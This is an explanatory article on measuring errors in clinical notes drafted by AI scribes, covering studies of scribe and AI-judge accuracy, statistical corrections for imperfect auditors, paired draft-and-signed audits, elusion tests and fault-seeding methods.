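Notes written by clinicians contain many mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. For *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 40 notes from one of these collections and found hallucinations in 32 and omissions in all 40. One note describes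 an examination of the left wrist, though the patient had complained of pain in the right arm. Many of the omissions may be harmless, since a good note leaves out much of what people say. But if that note were the standard, an AI draft that correctly mentioned the right arm would be marked down.

### Checking notes against the consultation

A recording or transcript shows what people said, whether or not anyone reads the note carefully. It can't show what the doctor saw but didn't say, and parts of it may be inaudible. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible, but an AI scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. The recording shows that the scribe had no basis for this, but not whether the patient is allergic.

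That example comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the largest check of this kind described here. Three commercial scribes wrote notes from the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary-care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

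Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two AI models from different companies then compared each of these with the full transcript. Their instructions were to reject an error if rejecting it was at all defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 errors, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches could find the same error, so by one count the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

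Some of the errors were serious. One note halved a dose of paracetamol, and another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

No clinician had edited these notes, so 31.3% is an estimate of the draft error rate $q$, not the error rate after review. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which errors a doctor would have caught before signing.

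The scribes also had no patient records, which would normally supply a name and sex. If invented identities and dates don't count, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This is only a rough guide to how the products would do with records, because a record might prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld all 12 of a different set. This is good evidence that most of the 618 errors are real. But the clinicians also saw 13 proposed errors that the panel had rejected, and judged them all real. The panel may have been stricter than most clinicians would be, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever error they were shown. Since they turned down only one item out of 46, the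 results don't show which explanation is right.

The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if hospitals worry about errors in notes. They didn't use Composo's commercial products in the measurements. They have published their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the notes or the names of the scribes, so outsiders can't recheck the results for each scribe.

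### One set of notes, four error rates

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on their instructions. They had the stricter of the two AI reviewers judge 1,295 proposed errors from 115 of the notes again, using the same notes, transcripts and model settings. The new instruction was to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

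| Who judged the proposed errors | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter AI model, told to reject errors where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient AI model, with the same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| The full panel, with the same instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter AI model, told to keep errors worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one instruction raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the same notes contained an error. The model with the lenient instruction upheld every error that the panel had upheld and 889 more, so the two standards differ only in their threshold for counting something as an error.

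Fox and colleagues don't regard either figure as the true rate. This seems right, since the strict standard counts only errors that are hard to dispute, while the lenient one counts anything a careful colleague would still want to fix. A vendor that reports errors in 28% of its notes and a rival that reports 97% could have equally good products if they used different standards.

The standard also affects which edits count as corrections. The panel upheld only 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, but the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Moving a sentence from the history to the plan would therefore be a stylistic edit by the panel's standard but a correction by the lenient reviewer's. A hospital needs to use the same standard for drafts and edits. If it counted corrections leniently and found them in 40% of notes, then divided that by a draft error rate of 28% from a strict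 audit, it would get an impossible detection rate of 143%.

Omission counts also depend heavily on such choices. The panel upheld 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the omissions that the dedicated search proposed. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. It is debatable whether such a note is correct, because a doctor who checks only the "Allergies" section won't see a penicillin allergy recorded only in the history.

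### Experts who disagree

Experts can settle questions that a transcript can't, such as whether the dose a doctor named was safe or whether a missing symptom matters. These experts should be people other than the reviewer. In the Davis pilot, by contrast, physicians assessed drafts of their own notes.

Independent experts may disagree. *One note in three* cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether reported documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a scribe vendor's own study, also by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians working unaided flagged errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms.

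How much time and context the experts have also matters. When Fox and colleagues asked the physician on their team to grade ten missing facts that an AI system had rated critical, the physician rated only one as critical. On a second look, unblinded and with more of the context, the physician rated six as critical. The physician considered all ten clinically important, so the disagreement was about how important they were.

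A panel that agrees on written definitions before it starts will produce a more repeatable count, though the count will still reflect the judgment of whoever wrote them. Two clinicians, for example, used the same written definitions of severity to grade 32 errors from the scribes' notes. On a three-grade scale, they matched the existing grade in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away.

### AI judges and missing facts

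An AI judge compares the note with the source record and reports any errors. This can cost as little as five cents a note, so a hospital could check every note instead of a sample. But the errors it finds may not be the ones that matter most.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on 500 pairs of notes they had made. Each pair had an accurate note and a copy with one fact missing, added or altered. The judges scored every note separately, and the researchers calculated how often the flawed copy got the lower score. They counted a tie as half, so guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing ones.

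Fox and colleagues think this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. The judge can search the transcript for an allergy that appears in the note, and so detect an invented one, but nothing in the note prompts a search for a real allergy that was left out. Physicians in the patient-message simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI judges, although the two tasks were quite different.

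The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One system that works this way caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of accurate ones. A cheaper method, which did both steps in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, including nearly all of those where the missing fact appeared in another section of the note.

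These rates don't apply to other notes. The cheaper method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which works only if accurate notes reliably get full marks. On real notes from the three scribes, it would have flagged 44% of those in which the panel had found no errors. A hospital would have to find a new threshold using its own notes.

Gupta and colleagues, who work for the scribe vendor Suki AI, found that the form of the question also affects how accurately a judge detects misplaced text. A judge asked one broad question found every flaw the researchers had planted, but it also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. The researchers then asked separate questions about each pair of sections, such as whether any of the plan had ended up in the history.

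The researchers measured the improvement with *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge that flags notes at random and 1 for a perfect judge. The separate questions raised it from 0.30 to 0.72. Part of this gain came from better-written prompts, and when they put equal effort into both versions, the gain was between 0.19 and 0.26. Flaws in real notes were also much harder to find than planted ones. In notes where clinicians had marked misplaced text, the judges found only 13% of it.

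### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Whether the auditor is a person or an AI system, some wrong notes will pass and some correct notes will be flagged. If we know how often each happens, we can estimate the true share of wrong notes. Let $p$ be the share of notes that the auditor flags and $\pi$ the share that are truly wrong. The flagged notes are the wrong ones that the auditor catches plus the correct ones that it flags by mistake:

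$$p = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose an auditor flags 12% of signed notes and has a specificity of 95%, so that it wrongly flags 5% of correct notes. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true share of wrong notes is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. If its sensitivity is only 50%, the share is 0.07/0.45, or 15.6%. For every 1,000 notes:

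| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 93 | 156 |
| Wrong and flagged | 75 | 78 |
| Correct but flagged | 45 | 42 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong and missed | 19 | 78 |

So 12% could be too high or too low, depending on the auditor. Specificity matters at least as much as sensitivity when errors are uncommon. If sensitivity stays at 80% but specificity is 90% instead of 95%, the estimate falls from 9.3% to 2.9%, because most of the flags would then be false alarms.

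The denominator is Youden's J, so a poor auditor gives an unstable estimate. The AI system that catches 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flags 2.7% of accurate ones has a J of about 0.22. If it flagged 5% of a hospital's notes, the corrected share with an omission would be 10.5%. But the 2.7% comes from three false alarms in 112 notes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 7.6%. The estimate would be 17.3% at the low end of that range and negative at the high end, where false alarms alone would produce more flags than the hospital had.

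The sensitivity figure also has to apply to the notes being audited. Reviewers probably remove the most obvious errors, so those left in signed notes are likely to be harder for an auditor to find. If an auditor catches 80% of the errors in unreviewed drafts but only 50% of those in signed notes, a hospital that uses the 80% figure for signed notes would report that 9.3% of them were wrong, when the true figure was 15.6%.

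## Auditing documents independently of the reviewer

An auditor who applies the same standard to a draft and to its signed version can measure the AI system and the review separately. The hospital saves every draft before the doctor opens it. After the doctors have signed, it picks documents at random, and someone other than the signing doctor compares both versions of each with the source.

Suppose an auditor does this for 500 documents and gets these results:

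| | Signed version right | Signed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 435 | 5 | 440 |
| Draft wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The draft error rate $q$ is 60/500, or 12%. Reviewers corrected 20 of the 60 wrong drafts, so the detection rate $d$ is 33%. The other 40, or 8% of all documents, still contain errors. Reviewers also introduced an error into each of five correct drafts, so 9% of the signed documents are wrong. All of these figures can be calculated without counting edits.

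If a doctor fixes one error and makes another, the table counts the document as wrong both times. The auditor should therefore also record whether the original error is still there.

Auditing only the drafts would have given the 12%, which measures the AI system but not the review. Auditing only the signed documents would have given the 9%, which depends on both. The same 9% would result if 9% of drafts were wrong and nobody read them, or if 45% were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those. Still, a hospital that can do only one audit should probably audit the signed documents, because they affect patients.

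Judging both versions of the same documents also lets the auditor separate the errors reviewers catch from the errors they introduce. With separate samples, the hospital would see only that the error rate fell from 12% to 9%, and might conclude that reviewers catch a quarter of errors. They actually catch a third, but the errors they introduce make the overall fall smaller.

An audit of 200 documents would easily distinguish teams A and B, which no edit log could do. On average, the auditor would find 10 wrong drafts at team A and 80 at team B, and reviewers would have corrected eight at each. The estimate of $d$ is much less precise for team A because it depends on only 10 drafts. Eight corrections out of 10 are compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%, while eight out of 80 give a range of about 4% to 19%. When fewer drafts are wrong, an auditor must read more of them to estimate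 $d$ precisely, which is one reason to plant known errors.

Auditors miss errors too. If they miss the same share of corrected and retained errors, the estimate of $d$ is still right. But an error the doctor missed is probably harder for the auditor to find as well, which would make the estimate too high. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one error and the doctors corrected 50 of them. An auditor who finds 45 of the corrected errors and 25 of the retained ones would calculate a detection rate of 45/70, or 64%, when the true rate is 50%. False alarms make the estimate too low. If the auditor wrongly marks a correct sentence as an error, the doctor will usually have left it alone, so the auditor will count it as an error the doctor missed.

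### Dictated notes before and after checking

*For the record* attributes the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% to human review. Those figures come from an audit of notes at successive stages. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

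To create the reference standard, a student replayed each recording at different speeds and made a new transcript. Annotators then compared all three versions with this transcript. Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning that the errors could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor |
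|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Errors of any kind | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, including a drop of 106 before the doctors reviewed them. The doctors then roughly halved the number that remained, which is useful but far less than the overall reduction of 88%. A doctor who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist to correct the draft first.

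The doctors also edited many more notes than they corrected. They made stylistic changes to 71 notes and added information to 59, while the number of notes with a significant error fell by 15. Someone with only the edit log would have seen changes to at least a third of the notes and might have felt reassured.

Some doctors evidently signed without reading closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. In another note, "as needed" was missing from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

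The totals include any errors that people introduced, so they don't give the exact detection rate. Transcriptionists introduced some, such as "hom" for "him". The study may also have undercounted errors in the later versions, because the students consulted the transcriptionist's text as they listened and could have copied its mistakes into the reference transcripts.

These percentages are out of date because the software of 2016 transcribed a doctor's dictation, whereas an AI scribe composes a note from a conversation. The method still applies to AI scribes much better than the percentages do.

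### Choosing the documents and the auditors

The audited documents need to be a random sample of everything the doctors signed. In the Stanford pilot, physicians chose which summaries to give feedback on, and those may have differed from the ones they ignored. Drawing the sample after the doctors sign also keeps them from reading the chosen documents more carefully than the rest.

The auditor should also wait until the doctor has signed before judging the saved draft. An auditor who saw a tenfold overdose earlier would have to warn the doctor, and the hospital would never learn whether the doctor would have caught it without the warning. Waiting means some dangerous errors will already be in the record when the auditor finds them, so the hospital needs a quick way to correct signed documents.

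Auditors shouldn't know which version they are reading, who wrote it or what the doctor changed. An auditor who sees the edits may assume that every deleted sentence was wrong. The hospital can remove formatting that reveals the source and present the versions in random order, but an auditor who reads both may recognise the second one. Giving the versions to different auditors avoids that, but if one auditor is stricter than the other, a document can appear to improve when its text hasn't changed.

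Unedited documents can be used to measure how inconsistent the auditors are. The draft and the signed copy are identical, so if auditors flag the first but pass the second, the difference can only come from the auditors. If that happens in 4% of identical pairs, an apparent correction in 4% of edited documents is little evidence that reviewers fixed anything.

Two auditors will find more errors in a document than one auditor will. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators both read a subset of 33 versions and found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of those were found by both. Most of the other 158 were minor changes to ordinary words, though 32 concerned clinical information. If each annotator found about 250 errors, and they found them independently, the total would be about 250 × 250/171, or 365, so both would have missed about 36. The true total is probably higher, because some errors are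 hard for everyone to see.

When the two disagree, they can discuss the case or ask a third person to decide. Because this takes time, Zhou and colleagues had both annotators read only 5% of the versions.

Separate counts by severity and type are worth the extra work. A single detection rate for the dictated notes would hide large differences in what the doctors corrected:

| Type of error | After the transcriptionist | Signed by the doctor | Net reduction |
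|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Physical examination | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| Words misheard because of pronunciation | 99 | 58 | 41% |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |

The rows overlap because a missing word can be a drug name, and some counts are small. Even so, a hospital that checked only medication lists would judge the review much too favourably. A missing word is also not quite the same as an omitted symptom.

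### Reading the drafts that nobody changed

At a clinic with a low edit rate, most documents are unedited, and any errors in them are retained errors by definition. Lawyers use an *elusion test* in a similar situation. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. There may be millions to search, so software or keywords select the likely ones, and the rest form the *null set*. For the test, someone reads a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.

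A 2018 court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* describes a dispute over whether to do this. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants proposed to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain documents were missing. The defendants' proposal is like a hospital examining its unedited drafts only after a complaint, because both require someone to notice a problem first.

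Definitions of the null set vary. In a patent case that the law firm Sidley summarises, a court-appointed special master included in it documents that people had read and judged irrelevant, as well as those that no search term matched. This broader definition suits drafts better, because unedited drafts include some that doctors read and approved and others that they never read.

The test also takes little work for unedited drafts, because the draft and the signed version are the same text and the auditor can judge both in a single reading.

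An elusion test can still be badly misleading on its own. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other four million. An elusion sample of the unread documents suggests that they include 80,000 relevant ones, so the search seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. But an expert then samples the documents that people did read and finds that 25,000 of those marked relevant weren't, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were. The search really found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

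Forrest works for a company that analyses legal documents and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But a recent comparison supports him. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the law firm Redgrave had a team of 24 people and a generative AI tool review the same 45,004 documents. The team, working with older software, found 64% of the relevant documents. According to ACEDS, the elusion sample for that review had suggested 100% because it covered only documents the software had discarded. The reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

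With AI drafts, the equivalent mistake is to check only the unedited ones and assume the edited ones are correct. Physicians in the patient-message simulation often edited a reply but left a serious error in it, so an auditor needs to sample both edited and unedited drafts.

A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires a sample from every group of documents. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* explains that an expert reads 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed, all mixed together so that the expert can't tell which group a document came from. Knowing the group could bias the expert, just as an auditor who knew that a draft had gone unedited might expect to find nothing wrong with it.

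Here is how a clinic with 10,000 drafts and a 4% edit rate could apply the same idea, assuming that reviewers introduce no errors:

| | Unedited | Edited | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Documents sampled | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong drafts in the sample | 12 | 90 | |
| Still wrong after signature | 12 | 30 | |
| Estimated wrong drafts in the whole group | 288 | 180 | 468 |
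| Estimated wrong signed documents | 288 | 60 | 348 |

The clinic's draft error rate is about 4.7%, and its reviewers corrected 120 of 468 wrong drafts, or 26%. The clinic sampled half of its edited documents but only 4% of the others, so each group has to be weighted by its total size. Dividing the 42 wrong signed documents in the sample by the sample size of 600 would give an error rate of 7% for signed documents, twice the correct figure of 3.5%.

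Most of the uncertainty comes from the unedited group. Finding 12 errors in 400 documents is compatible with anything from about 150 to 500 errors in the 9,600. Even ignoring the uncertainty about the edited group, the detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 36%. That range is wide, but it rules out a clinic whose doctors catch 80% of wrong drafts.

### Comparison with notes written without AI

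If 9% of signed documents are wrong, a hospital still doesn't know whether the AI tool has made its records worse, because doctors who write their own notes also make mistakes. Lijo proposes measuring the difference. Let $D_A$ be 1 if a document produced with AI contains an error that an independent audit would find, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $D_B$ be the same for a document produced without AI. The excess error rate is

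$$\delta = \Pr(D_A = 1) - \Pr(D_B = 1)$$

The auditor judges AI-assisted and unassisted documents after the work is finished, without knowing which are which. If 9% of AI-assisted notes and 12% of unassisted ones are wrong, $\delta$ is −3 percentage points, and the tool has helped even though reviewers miss many of its errors. The hospital should decide at random which visits use the tool. If doctors choose, they may save it for simple visits, which would make the tool look better than it is.

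Comparing error rates from separate studies is a weaker substitute. Zhou and colleagues found about 0.3 errors per 100 words in signed dictated notes, compared with 0.45 in typed notes in their earlier study. Dictation may therefore have left no more errors than typing, but the two studies could have differed in their notes, doctors and methods.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, using a 50-point scale that covers qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

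The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives average scores for three:

| Visit | Clinicians' notes | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure | 38.4 | 32.8 |

No doctor edited the AI drafts before the raters saw them, so this audit covers only the drafts. It suggests that a doctor who signs a scribe's notes without reading them will often sign something worse than a colleague would have written. It doesn't show whether AI-assisted notes are worse after review, and a quality score doesn't measure the share of notes that contain an error.

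The recordings were fairly demanding. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians were also writing for a study and may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day. The averages may hide a good product among the 11, and five visits are too few to represent ordinary practice.

The study design in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) could support a fuller audit. Nine physicians each saw four simulated patients. In two visits, the physician typed the note while a scribe ran in the background, which produced two independent notes of each conversation. In the other two, the physician edited the scribe's draft. The researchers recorded everything but measured only the time spent on documentation. An auditor with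 the same material could compare the physicians' own notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts with the recordings to estimate $q$, $d$ and $\delta$ together.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor reads 50 documents and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ clean documents in a row is $(1 - p)^n$. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

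$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. This *rule of three* is common in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Finding no errors in 50 documents shows only that the error rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

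| Clean documents | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

Lijo uses the rule to work out when a reviewer could stop checking. In his example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find none wrong to show that the error rate is that low.

Such an audit is also likely to succeed only if the drafts' error rate is well below the 0.85% threshold. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 352 documents is only 17%. Even if 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 70%. A single error in the 352 would raise the upper limit to about 1.3%, and the hospital would have to extend the audit to about 560 documents, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.85%.

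These limits assume that the auditor finds every error. An auditor who catches only half would need about 700 clean documents instead of 352 to support the same limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, saying that when a trial reports no side effects, one should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an auditor only skims the documents, passing them doesn't show that they are accurate, however many there are, and the same is true of a doctor who signs drafts without reading them.

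The result also applies only to the kind of document in the sample. If the 352 drafts come equally from 10 specialties, each specialty has about 35, and its own error rate could be as high as 8%. Finding no errors in unedited documents doesn't show how many errors the edited ones contain. If the vendor replaces the model, the old drafts no longer represent what doctors receive.

Finding a serious problem takes far fewer documents. If 20% of signed notes are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains no wrong notes is about 0.1%. A small monthly audit can therefore reveal that a hospital resembles team B, even though showing that it is as good as team A would take many months.

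### Time, privacy and deleted recordings

If an auditor needs 20 minutes to listen to a visit and check both versions of the note, 352 documents will take about 117 hours. A second auditor doubles that. An AI judge could read the documents at much lower cost, but the judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most omissions.

Audits can also be slow. Zhou and colleagues' analysis ran from June 2016 to November 2017, including the time spent developing their error classification. A hospital that took 17 months to audit its AI system would probably no longer be using that system when it reported the results. It could finish sooner by checking fewer documents against a short list of serious errors.

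Privacy is a harder obstacle because the best source for checking a visit note is a recording of a private conversation. *For the record* notes that products differ in how long they keep recordings and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients, but it also removes evidence that could show a doctor signed a note with the wrong dose.

One compromise is to choose a small random sample of visits in advance and keep those recordings only until the auditor has finished. The doctors shouldn't know which visits are in the sample. Patients would have to agree, and those who refuse may be the ones discussing sensitive matters. In one study that *For the record* cites, 81.6% of patients consented to an AI scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. Some patients said they would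 censor what they told the doctor. If patients reacted the same way to an audit, the sample could miss nearly half of all visits, and the conversations in it might be less candid.

Keeping the transcript and deleting the audio is less intrusive, but it hides transcription errors. In one dictated note, the software recorded a 17-year-old patient's age as 70. An auditor comparing the note with only the transcript would have found the same wrong age in both.

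If no record of the conversation survives, the auditor can still use the chart to check diagnoses, drug lists and test results, but not what the patient said. Discharge summaries are easier to audit because their source is the notes that the hospital keeps anyway. For visit notes, using simulated patients avoids the privacy problem, as in Murray and colleagues' study, but doctors may check a draft more carefully when four cameras are filming them.

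## Planting known errors to measure detection

Auditing 200 of team A's documents would turn up only about 10 wrong drafts, too few to estimate the detection rate $d$ precisely. A hospital can avoid this shortage by planting errors in drafts itself. It then knows what each error is and where it is, so it can quickly check whether the reviewer corrected it.

### Inserting an error and taking it out again

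The hospital starts from errors that auditors have found in its own drafts, such as a dose with two digits swapped or an allergy left out. A clinician writes new errors of the same kinds, in roughly the same proportions.

Software then picks drafts at random and changes one fact in each before the reviewer opens it. For example, it changes 15 mg to 50 mg in one note. The hospital saves the original sentence and a record of the change. The altered drafts go into the reviewer's ordinary queue unmarked, perhaps two in every 100.

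The doctor reviews and signs the note as usual, and a program checks whether the planted 50 mg dose is still there. Checking only whether she edited the note wouldn't be enough, because she may have changed something else. The hospital also needs rules for unclear cases, such as when a doctor deletes the whole sentence about the drug, which removes the wrong dose but leaves the note without any dose.

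The hospital holds the signed note until it has restored the correct text wherever a planted error remains. It then tells the doctor which fact it had changed, because otherwise she might remember the wrong dose.

### From planted errors to an error rate

Suppose a hospital plants 60 errors and its reviewers correct 24 of them. The detection rate is 24/60, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 53%. On ordinary drafts, the same reviewers have a corrective edit rate $e$ of 4%. (The hospital leaves the planted drafts out of this figure, or it would blame the AI system for its own errors.) Since $e = q \times d$, the draft error rate is

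$$q = \frac{e}{d} = \frac{0.04}{0.40} = 10\%$$

Reviewers correct 4% of drafts, so errors remain in the other 6%. The ends of the confidence interval give the range:

| Detection rate | Draft error rate | Errors retained |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 6% |
| 29% | 14% | 10% |

The range is wide, and would be a little wider if it included the uncertainty in the 4%. But it excludes both team A, which leaves errors in 1% of documents, and team B, which leaves them in 36%, while the edit rate alone could exclude neither.

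The calculation depends on separating corrections from stylistic edits. If the hospital used an edit rate of 13.6% that included stylistic edits, it would conclude that 34% of its drafts were wrong. Someone therefore has to sort the edits, or at least a sample of them.

Reviewers must also be as likely to catch a planted error as a natural one. Suppose the 60 planted errors were 30 wrong doses, of which reviewers corrected 20, and 30 omissions, of which they corrected four. Overall they caught 40%. But if three-quarters of the natural errors are omissions, the detection rate for natural errors is only about 27%. The draft error rate is then 15% instead of 10%, and 11% of documents keep an error instead of 6%. A hospital that knows the natural mix from its audits can use it to weight the detection rates for each type.

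### Fault seeding in software

Software engineers call this method *fault seeding*. According to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in 1972 for estimating how many errors a program contains.

An engineer plants $M$ faults in a program that already has an unknown number $N$ of natural ones. Testers then find $m$ of the planted faults and $n$ of the natural ones. If they are equally likely to find either kind, they should find about the same share of each:

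$$\frac{n}{N} \approx \frac{m}{M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{N} = n \times \frac{M}{m}$$

This is the hospital's calculation in another form, because $m/M$ is the detection rate and $n$ is the number of corrections.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, includes an example with 80 natural faults and 20 planted ones. A tester finds 25 faults, of which six are planted and 19 are natural. The estimate is 19 × 20/6, or about 63 natural faults. If the 25 had included five planted faults, the estimate would have been 80, the true number. With four, it would have been 105. Finding one fewer planted fault among the 25 can therefore raise the estimate by a quarter or more, which is a good reason to plant more than 20.

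If the tester finds no planted faults, the formula divides by zero. The report gives a modified version that avoids this by adding 1 to each count. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method.

Planting very few errors can also make detection look better than it is. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* points out that an engineer who plants one fault and finds it would conclude that testing had found every natural fault as well. The formula behind the rule of three gives the lowest detection rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result. If reviewers correct all five of five planted errors, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55%. If they correct all 20 of 20, it could be as low as 86%.

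### Two reviewers and no planted errors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back, then counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. This is *capture–recapture*. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits M. Hyman with the software version, in which two people debug copies of the same program without speaking to each other. The errors that the first person finds take the place of planted ones. If the two find $t$ and $s$ errors, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

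$$\hat{N} = \frac{s \times t}{c}$$

The earlier estimate of 365 errors, from the two annotators who read the same dictated notes, used this formula. A hospital could apply it to drafts without planting errors by having two reviewers check each draft separately.

The formula is inaccurate when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 200 drafts each contain one error. Each reviewer finds 80% of the 100 easy errors and 10% of the 100 hard ones.

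| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the second reviewer | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Estimate | 100 | 100 | 125 |

The combined estimate is 75 errors too low because the errors both reviewers found are mostly easy ones. Applying the formula to easy and hard errors separately gives the right answer, but only if someone can sort the errors by difficulty. The estimate for hard errors also depends on the one hard error that both reviewers found. If they had both found the same two, the estimate would have been 50.

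Reviewers who focus on different kinds of errors cause the opposite bias. If one concentrates on medication and the other on the physical examination, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.

Shared misses seem to be common in practice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader, an AI system, missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed. The two weren't fully independent, because the second reader could accept or dismiss what the AI system had flagged. A clinic that had only the two readers' findings would have no record of those 32 cancers.

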